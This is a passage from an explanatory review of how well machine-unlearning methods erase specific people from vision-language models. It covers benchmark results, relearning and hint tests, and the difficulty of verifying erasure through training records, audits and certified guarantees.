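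The smallest model's accuracy before it was taught about these people is uncertain. The main results give 27.78% for the five targets, but that would be 12.5 correct answers out of 45, which is not a whole number. For the other people, one table gives the same untaught model about 27% and another gives it 57%. If the higher figure is right, some of the reconstruction that seemed to survive unlearning in this model was not evidence of memory.

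LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 62.2% of reconstruction questions about the five targets correctly before teaching, but only 13.3% after MMUnlearner changed its image encoder. Because the score fell so far below its starting level, the edit probably trained the model to avoid the right answers.

Only R2MU returned the models roughly to where they started. The method was designed for text-only reasoning models and disrupts a model's internal representations of the data to forget. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it brought identity, binding and reconstruction back to exactly their untaught levels, and attribute recall to within two points. But it also in effect undid the teaching about the 55 people the model was supposed to keep, cutting attribute recall for them from 100% to 9.1%.

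Removing one person at a time appeared to work better than removing five. Sun and colleagues compared the two across five models and four kinds of question, and in 16 of the 20 comparisons more information survived when they removed five people. They conclude that tests with a single person understate what remains. But in two of the Qwen3-VL models, single removals also did more damage to what the models could recall about others, so they may have seemed to work better only because they were more destructive. In the 4-billion-parameter model, attribute recall for other people fell to 68.6% after one removal but only to 93.7% after five.

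### Asking the question another way

The first section described an edited 4-billion-parameter model that often failed to give a person's attribute but could always name the person from the attribute. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Among facts that the taught models could give both ways, after the edit the smallest model could give the person's attribute for only 17% and the largest for 4%. They could still name the person from the attribute for 67% and 60%, respectively.

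One likely reason is that training lowers the probability of the fact as an answer, but the reverse question already contains the fact, so the model only has to produce the name. If Berg's bank details leaked, someone could paste an account number into the edited model and ask whose it was. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the same edit removed every reverse answer and left 20% of the forward ones.

Trying several starting points also recovers more of the removed attributes. In the edited version of the smallest Qwen3-VL model, asking by name recovered 25% of the attributes, using a face recovered 55%, and using a fingerprint recovered 41%. Trying all three would have recovered 71%. In the largest model, each route alone recovered less than 16%, but together they recovered 25%. *CAUSE* (2026) checks each fact in another benchmark to see whether text, an image or both can recover the answer. Conventional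 methods left many facts recoverable, and the paper's new method left the fewest.

Some of the correct answers that survive unlearning don't really show knowledge of the person. Averaged over 15 runs of MMUnlearner, at least one route still gave the right gender for every target and the right medication for 99%, compared with 31% for ID numbers and 32% for addresses. But 41 of the 60 people take no medication, so "none" is a good guess. The scoring also accepts any reply whose text contains the right answer. If the profiles use the words "male" and "female", a reply of "female" would count as correct for a man because it contains "male". ID numbers and addresses are better evidence, because each belongs to one person and is very hard to guess.

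### Does one part of the model hold the identity?

Sun and colleagues conclude that no single pathway in the model holds a person's identity. If one did, editing it should remove the person from every kind of question. They tested this by using MMUnlearner to change the image encoder, the language model or both, and the best choice varied with the model and the kind of question. In the smallest Qwen3-VL model, changing the encoder removed the most attributes, changing both parts worked best on identity questions, and changing the language model worked best on reconstruction. In the largest, changing the language model removed the most attributes, and changing the encoder worked best on identity questions and reconstruction. Changing both parts was not reliably better than changing one.

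Their conclusion fits the disagreement among tracing studies, but the evidence has weaknesses. In both models, the best and second-best results on reconstruction differ by only one question out of 45. Sun and colleagues also froze the image encoder while teaching the profiles, so the encoder cannot have stored anything new about these people, though changing it could still stop the model from recognising a face.

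A third of the attribute questions contain no picture, so they never pass through the image encoder. If the edit had changed only the encoder, those answers should not have changed, and attribute recall could not have dropped much below a third. But in the 8-billion-parameter model it dropped to 19.5%. The edit may therefore have changed other weights, which would make the comparison between parts of the model less informative than it seems.

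FIUBench gives a simpler reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a model stores a person. Ma and colleagues applied gradient difference to different parts of their model. Changing only the projector gave a membership score of 12.6, close to the 12.3 of the model that had never learned the targets. But because every question came with a picture, damage anywhere between the pixels and the answer could produce a good score, even if the facts remained in the language model and anyone could still get them by typing the name.

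Whether a fact survives unlearning may also depend on how the model learned it. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught models to name people from either pictures or written descriptions, then used one or the other to unlearn the names. Models that had learned from descriptions but unlearned with pictures lost much more of their ability to name people from pictures than from descriptions. Developers face the same mismatch if they use photographs to remove facts about Berg that the model learned from a newspaper.

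### From invented people to real ones

In all these tests, a model learns about people in a short burst of fine-tuning, whereas it learns about real people from scattered pages over a long period of training. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark based on real-world knowledge, to narrow this gap. Researchers make a model unlearn a fact using only text and then ask for it with a picture, or the other way round. The test pictures are never the ones used for unlearning.

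*ShadowBench* (2026) reports an attempt to make a text-only model forget Elon Musk. After one pass of unlearning, the model's answers had almost nothing in common with the correct ones, so an ordinary test would have counted him as forgotten. When asked indirect questions, the model still identified Musk as their subject and named him in its written reasoning. It stopped identifying him only when its general abilities were collapsing.

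The researchers then took 50 questions a model had answered correctly after naming the person in its reasoning, and told it not to mention the name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Some of that drop may come from the awkward instruction, or from choosing only questions the model had already got right. But the drop suggests that naming the person helped the model reach the answer, even though unlearning had suppressed the facts in its direct replies.

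## Can anyone verify that a person has been erased?

If a developer tells Anna Berg that it has erased her from a vision-language model, she may be able to disprove the claim with one new photograph that makes the model produce her name. Confirming the claim is much harder, because nobody can test every photograph and question that might still elicit information about her.

### Thirteen methods, ten celebrities

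Lin and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far on real people. They applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using ten celebrities the model could already name. Each method had to remove three (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne) and keep the other seven, including Arsène Wenger and Benedict Cumberbatch. They then showed each edited model 100 other photographs of each person. They asked an open question about the person's name, the same question reworded, and a yes/no question that supplied the right name.

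In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage of photographs of the three for which the model did not give the name or did not answer yes. "Kept" is the percentage of photographs of the seven for which it gave the name or answered yes.

| Method | Open: forgotten | Open: kept | Reworded: forgotten | Reworded: kept | Yes/no: forgotten | Yes/no: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 22.67 | 81.14 | 17.00 | 81.14 | 2.00 | 99.14 |
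| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 54.00 | 40.57 | 98.00 | 4.14 | 23.33 | 94.29 |
| UNDIAL | 99.67 | 2.71 | 100 | 5.29 | 36.00 | 83.43 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 | 40.29 | 93.00 | 41.00 | 7.00 | 95.00 |
| SLUG | 95.67 | 21.29 | 74.67 | 49.00 | 11.33 | 95.00 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 | 86.86 | 100 | 91.43 | 59.00 | 99.29 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 99.14 | 99.67 | 99.57 | 96.00 | 99.43 |

Gradient ascent made the model forget all ten people. HFRU matched its earlier results. It scored above 99% for both forgetting and keeping on the open question, and 96% for forgetting on the yes/no question. SLUG, which edits a single layer, seemed to remove the three people when the question was open, but its forgetting score fell from 95.67% to 11.33% on the yes/no question. RMU, which pushes the model's activations for the forget set in a random direction, gave different results even when the question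 was only reworded.

Lin and colleagues also average each method's six scores. The untouched model gets 50.5 and the model ruined by gradient ascent gets 50.0, so readers can't tell the two apart by their averages.

Other researchers need to confirm HFRU's results, because the five people who designed it also ran this comparison and had already tested HFRU on ten celebrities from the same dataset.

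The yes/no test has the same flaw as the binding questions in IDUnlearn-Bench, because the right answer was always yes. This could make methods like SLUG look worse than they are. After SLUG's edit, the model named the seven in only 21% of their photographs but answered yes for 95%. It may have recognised them but been unable to produce the name, or it may have started answering yes whatever the name. SLUG had also cut the model's average on four general benchmarks from 59.92 to 26.28, so odd behaviour would not be surprising. Asking about wrong names as well, as Vo and colleagues do, would show which explanation is right.

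A perfect removal might not score 100% on the yes/no question either. A model that had never encountered Alex Ferguson would hardly ever guess his name, but it might well agree that a photograph of an elderly man at a football ground shows Ferguson. Jia and colleagues aim for the answers a retrained model would give, but neither study has such a model, so both treat 100% as the ideal.

### Bringing the names back

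Lin and colleagues next gave the models a hint about each person's career or public role, without the name. SLUG's forgetting score on the open question fell from 95.67% to 67.33%, and RMU's from 54% to 20.67%, while HFRU's and MMUnlearner's did not change. The researchers conclude that many methods leave hidden associations that a hint can reactivate.

But hints also help the unedited model, which named the three people in 77% of their photographs without a hint and 90% with one. The edited models may therefore do better with a hint partly because they have fewer candidates to guess from. RAZOR's forgetting score fell by nine points, less than the unedited model's 12-point fall. SLUG's 28-point fall is harder to explain this way. Researchers could measure the effect of the hint alone by pairing it with a photograph of somebody else.

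Lin and colleagues also ran relearning tests, in which they briefly retrained copies of an edited model to see whether the removed knowledge returned. They retrained some copies on photographs of the three people and others on PACS, an object-recognition dataset unrelated to the ten celebrities. The smallest set of photographs of the three was 1% of the forget set, or about a dozen. The table shows how often each model gave the right name when asked the open question.

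| Method | The three: after unlearning | The three: after 1% of their data | The three: after 200 unrelated pictures | The seven: after unlearning | The seven: after 1% of the three's data | The seven: after 200 unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4% | 87% | 11% | 21% | 82% | 50% |
| RAZOR | 6% | 78% | 14% | 40% | 83% | 69% |
| RMU | 46% | 78% | 71% | 41% | 74% | 79% |
| UNDIAL | 0% | 15% | 27% | 3% | 65% | 97% |
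| HFRU | 0% | 16% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 86% | 99% |

Retraining on a dozen photographs cut SLUG's forgetting score by more than 80 points. HFRU's score fell much less on the open-ended question, but on the yes/no question it dropped from 96% to 38.67%. MMUnlearner was the most resistant on the open-ended question. Even after retraining on 10% of the forget set, its model did not name the three people in any of their photographs.

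For some methods, training on 200 unrelated pictures brought forgotten people back. UNDIAL, which trains a model to give the target's name a lower score, went from naming the three in almost none of their photographs to naming them in 27%. On the reworded question, the figure for RMU rose from 2% to 78%. These results contradict Lin and colleagues' conclusion that unrelated data does not bring forgotten people back and mainly harms what the model knows about others. Their results for larger amounts do fit that conclusion, since every model that still named the three after 200 pictures did so less often after 1,000.

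These are the clearest signs of suppression in the study. The model cannot have learned what Ferguson looks like from pictures of unrelated things, so the link between his face and his name must have survived the edit.

### The missing control

Recovery after retraining on the three people's own photographs is harder to interpret, because the edited model may have relearned their names from the training data. Lin and colleagues took the training answers from the original model, which usually gave the right name.

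To tell recovery from new learning, researchers need a control: a model that never knew these people, retrained on the same photographs and answers. SLUG's model named the three in 87% of their photographs after retraining, and the control could give that number three different meanings:

- If the control also reached about 87%, a dozen photographs would be enough to teach a new face, and the test would provide no evidence that SLUG had left anything behind.
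- If the control reached only 10%, SLUG's model must have had a head start, so some information about the three had survived.
- If the control did better than SLUG's model, the edit would have left an obstacle to learning these people.

A model's resistance to relearning a person could reveal that someone had asked for that person's removal. MMUnlearner's model still named none of the three people after retraining on about 40 photographs of each. If an ordinary model can learn a stranger from 40 labelled photographs, we would expect a model never trained on the three to learn them too.

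Nobody outside the company that built Qwen2.5-VL can retrain it with three celebrities left out of the data, but researchers could run easier tests. They could teach the edited model several people it had never been able to name, using the same number of photographs, and compare how fast it learned them with how fast it relearned the erased celebrities. They could also retrain the edited model on only Ferguson and Christie, then test it on Osborne. If it named Osborne, it could not have learned the name from the new data. For CLIP-type models, a proper control already exists, because Selvas-Sala and colleagues trained one model with their invented people and one without them.

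Lin and colleagues' results happen to include something close to the Osborne test. The retraining data did not include the seven other celebrities, yet SLUG's model went from naming them in 21% of their photographs to 82%, about the same as before unlearning. The edit had evidently blocked naming in general, and retraining on a dozen examples reversed this. Most of what returned about the three targets was therefore probably old knowledge too. After the same retraining, UNDIAL's model named the seven in 65% of their photographs but the three in only 15%, even though the retraining data included the three. UNDIAL had apparently weakened the model's ability to name the targets more than its ability to name other people.

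With more retraining data, new learning becomes the more likely explanation. When the data increased from 10% to 25% of the forget set, HFRU's model went from naming the three people in 8% of their photographs to naming them in 97%, while its score for the other seven fell from 99% to 47%. The model was probably learning the new data at the expense of the old, so the results for the smallest amounts of retraining data are the most informative.

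### Why the weights can't prove it

All these tests look for failures. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer could not prove success by publishing the edited weights, because different training data can produce the same weights.

A dishonest developer could forge training records to hide that a model was trained on Berg's photograph. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step averages the changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose her photograph is in a batch of three pictures that would change one weight by 4, −1 and 0, an average of 1. Three other pictures might change it by 2, 1 and 0, which also average 1. Without changing the model, the developer could replace the first batch with the second in the records, which would then show a plausible way to reach the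 same weights without her photograph.

A real network has too many weights for a perfect match, but a checker has to allow small differences because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues worked with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and found substitute batches of 1,000 examples that led to almost the same weights as the original training step. The two sets of weights were only about 0.000001 apart, and larger batches generally reduced the distance. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a suitable procedure, and that an outsider has to be able to check this.

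The argument does not help a developer whose model still names Berg. If the model correctly names Berg in a new photograph, that is strong evidence that it has kept the link, whatever the records show. The difficulty arises when the model does not name Berg and the developer offers its records as proof of erasure.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied two ways of checking a developer's claim to have retrained a model. In one, people plant marked examples in their data, ask for their deletion, and test whether the model still reacts to the marks. In the other, the developer records each retraining step so that someone else can repeat it. Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could pass both checks and still preserve much of the deleted data's influence by favouring remaining examples that have a similar effect. The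 developer would have a motive, since honest unlearning can reduce accuracy and take computing time. Planted marks would be little use to Berg, because the developer collected her photographs before she knew about it.

Later work gives more reason to think forged records can be caught. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) describes two earlier replies to Thudi and colleagues. Baluta and colleagues found that tiny rounding errors grow during training and make an exact forgery unrealistic. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does.

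Dixit and colleagues calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. If a substitute must match the original step to within a tolerance ε, the volume of possible examples that qualify shrinks roughly like

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where d is how many numbers describe an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 8, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 would make this volume 10,000 times smaller. A forger would therefore need very unusual examples, which a statistical check of the training data might detect.

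This result rules out finding a close match by luck, but a forger can search for one. It also doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues, whose dishonest developer uses ordinary examples from the remaining data and actually carries out the recorded steps, so a checker may find no strange example or numerical error. The checker would have to show that the developer had not chosen the batches at random. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against both ways of choosing substitutes, as part of a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data.

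Even a flawless proof of this kind covers only the data the developer listed for deletion. If the list left out a group photograph whose caption names Berg, the proof would be valid even though the model might still contain information about her.

### Building removal into the training

Developers can plan ahead so that exact retraining takes less computation. Thudi and colleagues describe one way to do this, called sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate network on each, and combines the networks' outputs. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network trained on it. With 20 shards, that takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

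This works less well for a person than for a single file. If 25 pictures of Berg were scattered at random over 20 shards, they would land in about 14 of them, and the developer would have to retrain most of the system to remove them. The developer could put all the pictures of each person in one shard, but it would first have to identify everybody in its data. Each network also learns from less data, which can make the combined model worse.

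Certified unlearning avoids full retraining and offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let U be the unlearned model and R a model produced without the forget set. Both are partly random, because training involves chance. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee requires

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

and the same with U and R exchanged. Here ε and δ measure how far apart the two may be. Suppose a test wrongly reports a trace of Berg in 1% of models that never saw her. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, the test can report a trace in at most 1.1% of unlearned models, so it is almost useless for telling them apart. If ε is 5, the limit is 148%, which is no limit at all.

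The definition comes from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model, usually by adding noise. A developer could train the whole model this way and have much less to unlearn later. But the protection is weaker for a person who appears in more examples. If ε is 0.1 for one picture, it is 2.5 for 25 pictures, and the same test could then report a trace in up to 12% of models.

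Most certified methods also assume that the training loss has a simple shape with one lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks. A few recent methods drop this assumption. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested two of them along with several methods that offer no guarantee. Their audit works as follows:

1. Choose half of a pool of data batches at random, and train a model on them together with the data it should keep.
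2. Unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Have an auditor examine the final model and guess which batches it unlearned and which it never saw. The auditor may skip uncertain cases.
4. Repeat this several times, and work out from the number of correct guesses how large ε must be at least.

If unlearning is perfect, the auditor can only guess and will be right about half the time. On small everyday images and Shakespeare's writing, the two certified methods gave very low minimum values for ε. Methods without a guarantee, including gradient ascent, often gave values above 50. Since e<sup>50</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a guarantee that weak would be meaningless.

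The audit can disprove a guarantee but cannot prove one, because a better auditor might have found more. It also takes repeated rounds of training and unlearning, and the auditor must know the starting weights and the order of the data. This suits it better to comparing methods on small models than to checking whether Berg has been removed from a large one. The 13 methods that Lin and colleagues compared do not appear to come with such guarantees.

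*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a test for statistical independence in place of comparison with a retrained model, because outsiders generally can't audit a definition based on a model nobody has. The paper proves that a model which passes this test and remains useful enough is also close to the retrained one. The test could suit a well-defined attribute in a dataset, but it is less clear how to apply it to one person who appears in unlabelled photographs all over the web.

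### Deleted data and a forgotten person

Retraining might still not give Berg what she wants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse, removing the influence of particular training data and stopping a model from producing particular content. Retraining guarantees only the first. If a developer removed every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrained the model, it might still draw something like him by combining what it had learned from other images.

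A model can't work out the name that goes with a face by combining general knowledge, because names are arbitrary. But it could read Berg's name from a badge in the photograph, guess her job from her uniform, or use an article about her supplied by the user. None of this would mean the retraining had failed.

Bogen and colleagues also argue that developers can delete specific items from a dataset but have no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim into a list of items to delete. Berg's request covers her named portraits, which are specific items, but also "everything that could help the model recognise me", which is open-ended. That might include uncaptioned photographs, an old nickname or pictures with her in the background.

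They doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, but they think it can support some policy aims. They suggest that policymakers reconsider what counts as a reasonable best effort when a developer relies on unlearning. For Berg, this could mean asking which data the developer searched for, which tests it ran, and whether the model still names her.

### What Berg, a regulator and the developer could check

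Berg can test whatever the developer lets her query. If the model provides match scores, she can run an identity inference test with her name and some photographs. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using the test to find out whether a company has someone's data and then requesting deletion. She could run the test again afterwards.

A positive result would be fairly strong evidence that removal had failed, as long as the model couldn't have guessed her name from her appearance. Webster and Furon's tests of models trained on blurred faces show that an outside audit can expose a privacy measure that doesn't work.

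A negative result is much weaker evidence, because these tests miss many of the people in the training data. The best detection rate that Webster and Furon measured was about 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. If half of all removals fail and the test performs at those rates, a negative result for Berg would still leave a 29% chance that her removal had failed.

The real chance could be higher, because an edit may keep the test from detecting the person without removing them from the model, as Hintersdorf and colleagues' backdoor method probably did. A developer who knows which test Berg will use could also train the model to pass it.

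| Who is checking | What they could check | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Berg | Whether the public product names her from new photographs or gives facts about her | Whether the model has lost the information or a filter is hiding it |
| A regulator | The developer's records, its training data and the model without filters | Whether the records are honest and the deletion list is complete |
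| The developer | Both versions of the weights, the activations and all the training data | How a model retrained without Berg would behave, unless it trains one |

Open weights would bring Berg closer to the developer's level of access. An expert working for her could remove any filters, look for her identity in the model's earlier layers and run relearning tests. But the expert would still need something to compare the results with. Zhang and colleagues point out that measures such as accuracy and relearning time are hard to interpret without a retrained model, which the people asking for deletion don't have.

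A regulator could ask for more than proof that the model no longer answers questions about a person, because the EDPB's test for anonymity also requires the developer to consider what someone could extract from the weights. The regulator could have independent experts compare the original and edited models, using questions and photographs the developer had not seen. It could also require a relearning test, which retrains the edited model on data about some of the removed people and checks whether it recalls the others.

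The developer is in the best position to create a control, but it has to do so before training. It could add several hundred invented people to the training data, each with a known number of pictures, and keep a similar group out. After training, it could apply its removal method to some of the added people and compare the results with those for the group it left out. This would give a failure rate for people with about as many pictures as Berg has, but it would not show whether Berg herself was gone. Someone outside the company should choose which invented people to remove and run the tests, because the developer has an interest in a low failure rate.
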